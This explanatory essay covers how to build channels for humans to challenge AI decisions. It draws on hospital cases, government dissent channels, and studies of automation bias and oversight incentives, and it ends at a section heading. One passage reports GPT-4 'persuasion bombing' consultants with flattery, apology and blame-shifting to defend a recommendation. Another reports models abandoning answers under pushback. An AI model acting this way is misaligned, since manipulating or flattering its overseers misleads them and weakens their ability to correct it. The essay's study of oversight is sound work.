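# Designing channels for human overseers to challenge AI decisions: lessons from institutional dissent

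## What a challenge channel is and what it is made of

A challenge channel lets a person who oversees an AI system object to one of its decisions, have the objection reviewed by someone who can change the decision, and escalate it if nobody acts. Government departments and regulators have run similar channels for their own staff for decades, and courts have recorded disagreement among judges for centuries.

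Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, that shows what happens without a challenge channel. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids at once, and the charge nurse, who was directing Hart's work, told him to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

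The hospital would not comment on the case, so this account comes largely from Hart. He says that he spotted the error and explained it to the person giving the order, but that the outcome of the dispute still depended on whether a doctor happened to be within earshot.

### Terms

An overseer is a person with the task or authority to check an AI system's decisions. Hart was one, and so is a safety researcher at the company that built a model. A challenge is a stated objection to a decision, made to someone who can change it, so complaining to a colleague who has no say does not count. An override happens when an overseer replaces or cancels one AI decision on their own authority, as the physician did with the sepsis alert. Hart could not override the decision because he had no authority to order a different treatment. He could only decline to give the one he thought dangerous. Escalation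 means passing a challenge to a person or body with more authority, which happened by accident in Hart's case.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as giving answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that people overseeing agents have to assess what the agent did along the way as well as what it produced, and that some mistakes, such as deleted files and erased databases, cannot be undone. Hart had time to object before anyone gave the fluids, but an agent's overseer may not learn of an action until it is over.

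Challenges are part of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give named people the job and train them for it. These people monitor the system, assess the risk in what they see, decide whether to act, and intervene. The intervention changes how the work goes, and they resume monitoring. For example, a radiologist who reads head scans with an AI tool sees that the tool has missed a haemorrhage, judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and corrects the report.

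The radiologist can fix that report but cannot retrain the tool. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, overseers deal with single outputs as they appear. In the systemic layer, developers and others watch performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. An overseer who finds a risk they cannot deal with flags it to another layer. A challenge channel is the mechanism that determines where that flag goes and who has to answer it.

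### What an overseer can challenge

An overseer may object to a single output or action, to a pattern of errors in a system, or to the decision to deploy the system. Hart objected to a single output and the order that followed from it.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its AI monitoring tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. Mitchell's figure is an estimate, and because his complaint is about a pattern, overriding individual alerts would not settle who is right. Someone with access to the logs would have to count the alerts and check what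 happened to the patients.

In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, challenged the deployment by using a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management. The nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts, and Beebe says management had few clear answers. Managers told them it could help catch haemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate and breathing come late in a stroke, well after slurred speech or trouble rousing the patient, neither of which the device measured. UC Davis Health dropped the BioButton after about a year, explaining that its alerts offered no clear advantage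 over existing monitors. The nurses had argued something similar, but their argument may not have been the reason for the decision.

Different people have the power to resolve each kind of objection. A physician can cancel an order on the spot, but only whoever maintains the system can change an alert threshold, and only management can withdraw a device. An organisation that gives its overseers only an override button has provided only for objections to individual decisions. If a hundred nurses press it for the same reason, the result may be a hundred separate cancellations that nobody recognises as one complaint.

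### The stages of a challenge

A challenge passes through six stages, one of them optional.

1. Noticing. An overseer sees that a decision is wrong, or probably wrong. If nobody does, the rest of the channel has nothing to work on.
2. Filing. The overseer puts the objection to someone who can act on it. Where there is no known route, the objection stays in the overseer's head or goes to people who can do nothing about it.
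3. Protection of the filer. The organisation prevents retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because they raised a challenge, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Without protection, colleagues watch what happened to the last objector and keep quiet.
4. Review and reply. Someone examines the objection, reaches a view and explains it to the overseer. If no reply comes, people conclude that filing is a waste of time.
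5. A hold, in some cases. A hold is a pause on carrying out the decision while the review goes on. Without it, a reviewer can agree with the objection after the damage is done.
6. The record. The organisation keeps the objection and the answer, including the objections it overruled. Otherwise nobody can tell that the tenth complaint repeats the previous nine, or find out later that an overruled overseer was right.

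Real cases do not follow this order exactly. People weigh the risk of retaliation before they file, and with a fast-moving agent the hold may have to come first. Hart's refusal worked as an unofficial hold because it delayed the fluids while the argument went on.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, gives an example of a missing filing route. Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real nurses, spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system. She finds nobody and works the shift she had asked not to work. Her story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

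Legislators have begun to address protection for people who challenge AI decisions. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when decision-support software informs care. He vetoed another, AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override such software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, Newsom objected that the anti-retaliation provisions would leave the Labor Commissioner deciding questions of clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. Any protection scheme faces this difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether an override was reasonable in order to tell retaliation from deserved discipline, and the bodies that handle employment disputes may not be equipped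 to do that.

The risk of challenging an AI system can also come from outside the employer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a finding that doctors who go against an AI system could be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Doctors could therefore have a reason to avoid overriding the AI even if their hospital promised never to punish them for it.

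### Three older forms of organised disagreement

A dissent channel is a formal route, outside the ordinary chain of command, for members of an organisation to object to its decisions. The US State Department has the oldest one in the federal government. It grew out of the conflicts over the Vietnam War. Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel* dates the right to dissent to February 1971 and the channel's official creation to April 1972.

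A devil's advocate is a person or unit appointed to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. The Catholic Church established the office in 1587 and gave a canon lawyer the job of arguing against proposed saints. Israeli military intelligence later set up a unit to argue against the agency's own assessments. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view.

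A recorded minority opinion is a written statement of disagreement, kept or published beside the decision it opposes. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, the Mishnah, the early compilation of rabbinic law, records lone opinions even though the law follows the majority because a later court may want to rely on them. Without a recorded minority view, the later court could reverse the ruling only if it exceeded the earlier one in both wisdom and number. The practice developed differently in common-law countries. Entrikin (2019) recounts in *Global Judicial Transparency Norms* that the justices of the early US Supreme Court followed English custom and announced their opinions aloud one by one, so any disagreement was audible in the courtroom. Majority and minority opinions in the modern sense appeared in the first decade of the nineteenth century.

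These forms cover different parts of the sequence above. A dissent channel covers the steps from filing an objection to receiving a reply. Appointing a devil's advocate is a way to get an objection when nobody has volunteered one, and a minority opinion is part of the record.

Dissent channels differ in what they require leaders to do. In 2020, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reviewed the channels at six US agencies. Its report, *Stifling Dissent*, distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which only make leaders aware of an objection, from resolution mechanisms, which also require an investigation and a conclusion. The State Department runs the best-known reporting mechanism, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA have resolution mechanisms. Resolution takes longer and requires more of senior staff, but POGO judges it much more likely to produce identifiable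 changes.

Some of that advantage may come from the subject matter. Resolution mechanisms exist mostly in agencies whose disputes are technical, and a question about reactor safety is more likely to have a demonstrable answer than one about policy towards Syria. Challenges to AI decisions can be of either kind. A qualified reviewer can settle whether a dialysis patient should get a large volume of fluid. But whether a ward should have a monitoring device at all depends partly on money and on how managers want nurses to spend their time, so a reviewer's investigation of the facts may not end the disagreement.

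### Outcomes and evidence

Four outcomes matter in judging a channel. The first is uptake, or how often the people entitled to use the channel do so. The second is retaliation against people who use it. The third is the effect on decisions, measured most simply by the reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that change after review. The fourth is symbolic use, which means keeping a channel for the appearance of accountability while challenges have little chance of changing anything. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat quoted by POGO, compared the State Department's channel to a shredder. Gaube and colleagues see the same danger in AI oversight, where the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control and leave that person to take the blame for failures.

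These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Some former senior officials told POGO that low uptake may mean staff feel comfortable disagreeing informally, but many career employees attributed it to fear and futility. With AI, low uptake may also mean that overseers are missing errors. An organisation can test for this by planting known errors and checking whether overseers catch them.

The evidence on dissent channels consists mostly of surveys, case files and small samples of people who chose to come forward. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports on one such survey, in which 63 percent of participants felt they had been shut out of work activities. Such figures reflect what a small number of filers believe happened to them.

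The case files have a different weakness, because outsiders cannot see most of them. The State Department's retired holdings contain 404 dissent messages, and only some of the older ones are public. Working from the few available messages, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) concluded that they may rarely affect foreign policy. Berndt and Holzer say the messages do have an impact, often feeding into policy discussions or prompting a review. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they are better placed to know but may be less impartial. They also count influence on a discussion as impact, which is a lower bar than a change in policy.

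Research on devil's advocates relies mainly on laboratory experiments. These allow a clean comparison between appointed and sincere objectors, but the participants are usually volunteers who have little at stake and will not have to work together afterwards. Minority opinions provide the best data, because many courts publish how each judge voted. Entrikin cites studies of dissent rates in the US federal appellate courts and in Norway's Supreme Court from 1987 to 2014. But nearly all courts deliberate in secret, so the votes show who still objected at the end, not who raised a doubt and then dropped it.

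Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most research on people overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, with little from real workplaces. They tried to fill this gap by interviewing 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

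## Noticing that an AI decision is wrong

An overseer can only challenge a decision they suspect is wrong, and people who check AI output often let errors through. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. Checking is also hard to keep up when errors are rare, and an overseer who questions a chatbot may get a persuasive defence of the wrong answer. Some experts have the opposite bias and give an accurate AI too little weight, so encouraging them to override it more could make decisions worse.

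### Wrong grades with an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct an obviously wrong grade. In the preregistered experiment, 1,339 teachers across Greece each reviewed one student exercise already graded 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had.

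The grade was always 5, which was three points off. In the harsh version, the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had answered only one correctly and deserved a 2. A checklist marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the right grade by counting. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The grading fairness gap was the distance between that grade and the right one. In the harsh version, a teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 8 had a gap of 0.

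When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of about 1.4 points short of the right grade under the colleague's label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent, compared with about 14 percent before the adjustment. The label was only part of the problem, since even teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake fell well short of the right grade on average, despite having the checklist.

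When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.9 points under the colleague's label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for this difference is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when the researchers analysed the harsh and lenient versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two. The similar gaps also don't mean that teachers handled lenient errors well, since both were larger than the gaps in the harsh version.

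Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggested in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that harshness matters because people read strictness in an AI as competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader offer some support. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent (the shares overlap, so they total more than 100 percent). Megalokonomou's explanation is tentative because the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, and in both versions they rated AI graders as less able than human ones.

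The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It widened the harsh gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points in each of these groups, but had close to no effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that some differences between the groups are uncertain. An organisation shouldn't pick its overseers by age on this evidence, but it also shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best checkers.

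No AI took part in the grading. The researchers wrote the wrong grades themselves, after comparing them with the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT-4o made on the same exercises. The experiment therefore measures how a label affects people who had no track record to judge the system by. They also had little at stake, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Real grading has no checklist, and the researchers acknowledge that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers rely more on the AI or think more independently.

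Overseers may miss an AI's error even when they see its consequences. DHInsights, a health news site, describes experiments in which Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues showed doctors an AI's mistaken classifications of patients along with the results of treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, yet the doctors judged it moderately effective. They did about as well as lay people had in an earlier study.

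### Paying people to look for rare errors

The teachers in Greece each saw one grade, which was wrong, but most of the AI decisions an overseer sees at work are right, and the wait between errors grows as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this makes oversight harder to pay for, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument.

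Checking an AI's decisions takes effort, and an employer usually can't see whether the checker has made it. The employer can see whether the final output was right, so it bases pay on that. But a checker who approves everything unread will also be right whenever the AI is. Effort changes the checker's pay only in the few cases where the AI fails, so as failures become rarer, the reward for correct output has to grow to keep the effort worthwhile.

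Suppose checking an output takes the checker $1 worth of effort and catches any error, and each uncaught error costs the organisation $500. The employer pays the checker a bonus for every output that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, a checker who skips the checks loses the bonus on one output in ten. A $10 bonus is then just enough to make checking worthwhile, because skipping loses the checker an average of $1 per output, the same as the effort of checking. The table gives the bonus needed at lower error rates.

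| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Average loss prevented by checking one output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $50 |
| 1% | $100 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.50 |

At a 10 percent error rate, the employer pays $10 to prevent a $50 loss. At 0.1 percent, checking isn't worth a dollar of effort. The paradox appears at 1 percent, where a dollar of effort would prevent a $5 loss, but the employer would have to pay $100 to make sure the check happens. According to the Wharton summary, a rational employer may delay adopting better AI, let the AI run unchecked and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

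More elaborate pay schemes don't get around this. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under simple bonuses the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also show that under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons between checkers, the payment may grow more slowly but still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

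The result depends on some assumptions that may not hold in a hospital or a government office. Pay in the model can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. In the 1 percent case, a $100 fine for each missed error would motivate the checker as much as a $100 bonus, at far lower cost to the employer. Professional discipline works somewhat like a fine. The checker in the model also cares only about money and effort, but Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give the fluids in Henderson, had no bonus to gain. The mathematics doesn't establish the claim in Wharton's summary that professional norms alone can't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails.

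Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of outputs and pay checkers a bonus for each one they catch, instead of paying for overall accuracy. If 5 percent of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus is $20, checking earns an average of $1 per output, however reliable the AI is. This works only if checkers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

An earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that people do put in less effort when the AI is good. Recruiters assessed résumés with better or worse AI support. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and ended up less accurate than those with the worse AI. Only the recruiters with the worse AI improved over time. Because Dell'Acqua deliberately varied the AI's quality, the experiment comes closer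 to testing the contracting argument than the Greek study does.

Workers may also misjudge how good the AI is. Yin and colleagues assume that the checker knows the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops this assumption and argues that workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI affect how they spend their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves what they and the AI achieve together.

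*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even a motivated supervisor can review only so much, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. In its example, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications a review agency receives. If better screening halves the error rate, the agency still approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. An organisation that judges its overseers only by their error rate would count this as an improvement.

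### Objecting to the chatbot

An overseer who doubts a chatbot's answer may start by asking the chatbot about it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of how a chatbot can respond. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports a sample of 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the output.

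The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and argued for alternatives. At first GPT-4 responded with more statistics and other supporting material for its original recommendation. When they pressed further, its replies became apologetic and flattering and promised more effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. As the questioning continued, GPT-4 used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. Some replies shifted the blame, for example by apologising for the confusion and then telling the consultant, who was challenging the recommendation, that they had provided no financial data. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

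It is unclear how far this applies. According to State of AI, a website that summarises AI research for companies, the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 could not do well. Stephen Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation isn't obviously a fault. The counts of tactics also don't measure how often those tactics led a consultant to give up a justified objection.

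Other tests found that models abandon their answers too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often language models switched to a user's answer after the user disputed theirs. They switched 56 percent of the time on average when the user gave a full rebuttal with reasons. The most effective casual rebuttal made them switch about 85 percent of the time, even though it gave them less information.

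GPT-4 kept its recommendation when the consultants pushed back, but the models in the later tests often dropped their answers when a user did. In both cases, the reply did not reliably show whether the objection was right. An overseer should therefore check a disputed answer against a source outside the conversation, such as the underlying records or a colleague. Randazzo and colleagues also suggest using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. The overseer would then not have to argue with the system under review, but the separate systems may have weaknesses of their own.

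### When overrides make decisions worse

The best evidence against pushing overseers to disagree more comes from radiology, although everything above suggests that organisations should do so. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several conditions.

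The radiologists read some cases from the X-ray alone, some with CheXpert's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the benchmark, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

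CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their own estimates about 18 percent closer to those predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, but uncertain predictions reduced it, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources:

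log odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction (b) and 0.88 for the person's own assessment (d), where 1 is full weight. An AI prediction that should by itself have multiplied the odds of disease (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent) by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

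If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI's prediction, they would still have done better with it than without it, because they would have adjusted their estimates in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat CheXpert's prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they had just read. For example, if a condition is present in 10 percent of patients, CheXpert might put the probability at 40 percent for one patient because of a faint shadow on the lung. A radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account and then raises their estimate because of the prediction has counted the shadow twice.

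So neither "trust the AI more" nor "override it more" is good general advice. Most of these radiologists would tend to make the diagnosis less accurate if they replaced CheXpert's judgement with their own reading of the same image. But their readings contained some information that CheXpert had missed. CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its judgement and theirs would have been more accurate than 86 percent. Since the radiologists combined the two badly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

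The Greek teachers seem to have deferred too much to the AI and the radiologists too little. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in almost every respect, including how good the AI was. The radiologists had read about CheXpert's performance and seen fifty examples of its output before they started, but they still gave its output too little weight. Informing overseers about an AI's accuracy may therefore not be enough to get them to rely on it to the right degree.

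### Which challenges to invite

The AI predictions did not bring the radiologists' estimates closer to the benchmark, but the clinical history did, by about 4 percent. Some of this small improvement may exist because the five specialists who set the benchmark had also read the history. But the history could plausibly help, because it includes information that CheXpert could not use, such as whether the patient has a persistent cough. A cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia. Without one, the cloudiness is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more serious possibility.

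Organisations should therefore most want to hear from overseers who know something the AI didn't. Melissa Beebe's objection to the BioButton at UC Davis Health drew on such knowledge, since the device didn't measure the early signs of stroke she described. Hart's objection did too, if the sepsis system had no information about the dialysis catheter. When an overseer has only the same evidence as the AI, the objection is still useful if a reviewer can verify it, as with a grade that doesn't match the number of correct answers. The case for an override is weakest when someone with a worse record than the AI has a different impression of the same image. Sending that disagreement to another reader would make more sense than letting either side win automatically.

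*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a similar division of work in fact-checking. Untrained online participants judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in mid-2024. When GPT-4o was confident, the participants would have done better to copy its answer. The researchers traced this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement and found little sign that they distrusted the AI. The best arrangement was to automate the cases where GPT-4o was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost nothing.

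If overconfidence is the problem, overseers need to learn how accurate both they and the AI are. The radiology paper cites a 2026 finding that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI assistance.

The case for overrides also weakens as models improve, at least in tasks where people have no extra information. The fact-checking researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With the newer model, the best arrangement would send a much smaller, though still substantial, share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

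The method assumes that the AI's confidence is well calibrated, so that statements it rates 95 percent likely to be true turn out true 95 percent of the time. This may no longer hold for new kinds of cases. Confident errors would then go through automatically with no overseer able to object, and the organisation would find them only if someone later checked a sample of the automated decisions.

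## Filing a challenge: how often formal channels are used

An overseer who suspects that an AI decision is wrong can file a challenge, but the record of older dissent channels suggests that few people do. No US government channel with known figures has averaged more than about 25 submissions a year.

### Counts from US agencies

POGO found that the State Department's Dissent Channel averaged five to ten messages a year over nearly half a century. Berndt and Holzer (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023) put the average at almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The department doesn't publish regular counts, so it is unclear how often staff have used the channel since.

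Use peaked in 1977, the first year of the Carter administration. The journalist Kai Bird reported 28 messages that year, while Berndt and Holzer give 33, and neither explains the difference. Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, attributes the peak to a political atmosphere that encouraged dissent, or at least didn't stigmatise it. But Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, filed as many as a dozen messages in 1977 after the embassy wouldn't forward his reports. He may have filed more than a third of that year's messages on either count.

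By 1983 the number had fallen to five, and Bird wrote that the channel was dying, but it seems to have recovered. Bird counted 123 messages up to late 1984, and the department's retired files now hold 404. If the two counts are comparable, about 280 messages came later, or eight to nine a year up to 2017. These figures count messages rather than signatories, so the 2017 memo against President Trump's travel ban, which more than 1,000 people signed, would count once.

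The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate processes for staff to object to drafts and to settled positions. From 2010 to 2018, staff objected to drafts almost 15 times a year and to settled positions a little over three times a year, according to POGO. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both processes, notes that the commission makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year.

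POGO suggests that staff use the process for drafts more because it is less involved and deals with proposals. It is also part of the normal workflow. Colleagues ask the people who helped write or review a draft to agree to it, and anyone who disagrees can file an objection then. An AI system that asks overseers to approve its outputs could similarly put an option to object beside the approve button.

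The US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's main foreign aid agency, opened its Direct Channel in 2011 to about 3,500 employees and even more contractors. Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator who helped create it, remembered it being used once before he left in 2013. Susan Reichle, a senior career official there until 2017, recalled a handful of submissions a year. POGO relied on their memories because USAID declined to provide figures.

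NASA's anonymous safety reporting system averaged almost 25 reports a year between 1987 and 2020, the highest average of these channels. Staff mail reports to an outside contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. NASA also has a broader process for dissenting opinions, but keeps no central record of them, so its use is hard to measure.

### Why people don't file

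Using the State Department's channel means going over a supervisor's head, which colleagues may see as arrogance or as proof that the dissenter couldn't persuade anyone through normal routes. Jonathan Addleton, a former ambassador who used the channel in 2012, told POGO that more cynical colleagues may suspect grandstanding. Reputation matters a great deal in the Foreign Service, which dismisses officers who go too long without promotion. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge US strategy in Iraq, advised a colleague to avoid it unless this was the issue of her career, because repeated use could make her look disloyal.

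The NRC has a similar problem, although its disputes are more technical. Troy Pruett, a manager who had filed an objection there, complained in 2017 that senior executives compared such filings to nuclear bombs. In the commission's own surveys, many filers reported reprisals.

Dissent also tends to come late. According to The Foreign Service Journal, strong dissent messages come from people who have exhausted their other options. The NRC expects anyone objecting to a settled position to have tried to resolve the matter informally first, or to explain why they haven't. By then the decision may be hard to reverse. Cassidy heard long afterwards that his memo on Iraq had merit, but not enough to stop a policy already under way. Bird reports that an officer in Poland used the channel to warn of coming martial law, and the Polish government imposed it before Washington replied.

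Other people may not know that a channel exists. POGO found only one official mention of the Direct Channel on USAID's website, in a field guide to preventing mass atrocities. Steinberg and Reichle regretted not doing more to promote the channel.

Reichle thought the channel was little used mainly because employees could easily reach the agency's leaders in other ways. POGO objects that this doesn't explain why contractors, who lacked the same access, didn't use the channel more. Steinberg noticed that after he announced the channel, more people wrote directly to his office, especially about human rights in Myanmar and Syria. The announcement may therefore have encouraged objections that were not counted in the channel's total.

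State Department officials had much the same argument in 1984. Alfred Atherton, the director general of the Foreign Service, told Bird that the fall in dissent messages might be a sign of success, because policymakers heard alternative views while drafting papers in Washington. Bird replied that officers abroad seldom took part in those debates, and quoted a Washington desk officer who admitted not reading embassy cables when busy. Informal routes can work well for people close to a decision but badly for everyone else. A safety researcher at an AI company may be able to talk to the team that trained a model, but a nurse whose hospital bought the model probably can't.

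Harrison's review for the NRC drew on interviews with senior managers, staff who had taken part in the processes, and outside groups. Harrison concluded that the number of objections doesn't measure how effective the processes are, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Nobody can count the disagreements that staff settle informally. Harrison also recommended that the office that runs the processes try to resolve a dispute as soon as it learns that someone is about to file, which could reduce the number of objections. A lower count could then mean that problems were being solved sooner, or that managers were talking people out of objecting.

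### When filing is worthwhile

A simple condition brings these reasons together. A person files when

p × V > c + q × L

where p is the chance that filing will change the decision, V is what the change is worth to the filer, c is the effort of filing, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss if retaliation comes.

Suppose a caseworker thinks an AI system is wrongly rejecting benefit claims from people with irregular incomes. To use invented numbers, the caseworker would give up 40 hours of their own time to see the problem fixed and thinks a challenge has a 10 percent chance of achieving this, so filing has an expected gain of 4 hours. Filling in the form takes 3 hours. The caseworker also sees a 5 percent chance of losing a promotion, which would be as bad as losing 200 hours, so this risk adds an expected loss of 10 hours. The total expected loss of 13 hours is larger than the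 expected gain of 4, so the caseworker doesn't file.

| Change to the channel | Expected benefit (p × V) | Expected cost (c + q × L) | Does the caseworker file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × 40 = 4 | 3 + 5% × 200 = 13 | No |
| Form takes half an hour | 10% × 40 = 4 | 0.5 + 5% × 200 = 10.5 | No |
| Anonymity cuts the risk of retaliation to 1% | 10% × 40 = 4 | 3 + 1% × 200 = 5 | No |
| Shorter form and anonymity | 10% × 40 = 4 | 0.5 + 1% × 200 = 2.5 | Yes |
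| Review before the decision is final raises the chance of success to 40% | 40% × 40 = 16 | 3 + 5% × 200 = 13 | Yes |

A shorter form reduces c, and so does publicizing the channel, because finding the right route is part of the effort. But neither helps much when the risk of retaliation is what mainly deters people. Penalties for managers who retaliate reduce q, and compensation for the people they harm reduces L. Requiring an investigation raises p, as does letting people object before a decision is final.

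Some features affect more than one term. Anonymity lowers q, but it can also lower p if the reviewer cannot ask the filer questions. If anonymity cut the caseworker's chance of success to 5 percent, the expected benefit would fall to 2 hours, and even anonymity and a shorter form together would no longer be enough. The NRC tries to avoid this by letting an anonymous filer use a surrogate, who passes messages between the filer and the reviewers.

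V is harder for an organisation to change. NASA's engineering directorate gives its highest award, which includes cash, to people who dissent to protect engineering integrity. The award doesn't depend on winning the argument, so in this condition it works like a reduction in c.

The decision to file depends on what potential filers believe about these terms. José Garzón, a USAID officer, used the Direct Channel in 2013 to object to the agency's lack of Hispanic staff. Steinberg told POGO that the agency responded by changing hiring standards that had screened out a disproportionate share of minority applicants. Garzón nevertheless felt that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat". Colleagues who heard only his side would have underestimated p. Harrison's interviews also suggest that expecting failure discourages filing. People seemed less willing to use the NRC's processes when they associated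 them with negativity, a main source of which was the belief that the processes were ineffective.

The condition also shows why an organisation may get too few challenges even if nobody retaliates. Fixing the AI system might be worth thousands of hours to the claimants, but the caseworker weighs the effort of filing only against their own personal benefit from the fix. An organisation that wants to hear about such problems has to make filing easier or more rewarding than the caseworker's interests alone would justify.

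Some people file with little hope of winning. Jack Perry, a State Department officer, used the channel to protest the Christmas 1972 bombing of North Vietnam, with no effect on policy. Someone in that position may simply want the objection on record, a benefit that p × V leaves out.

### Martha's Rule

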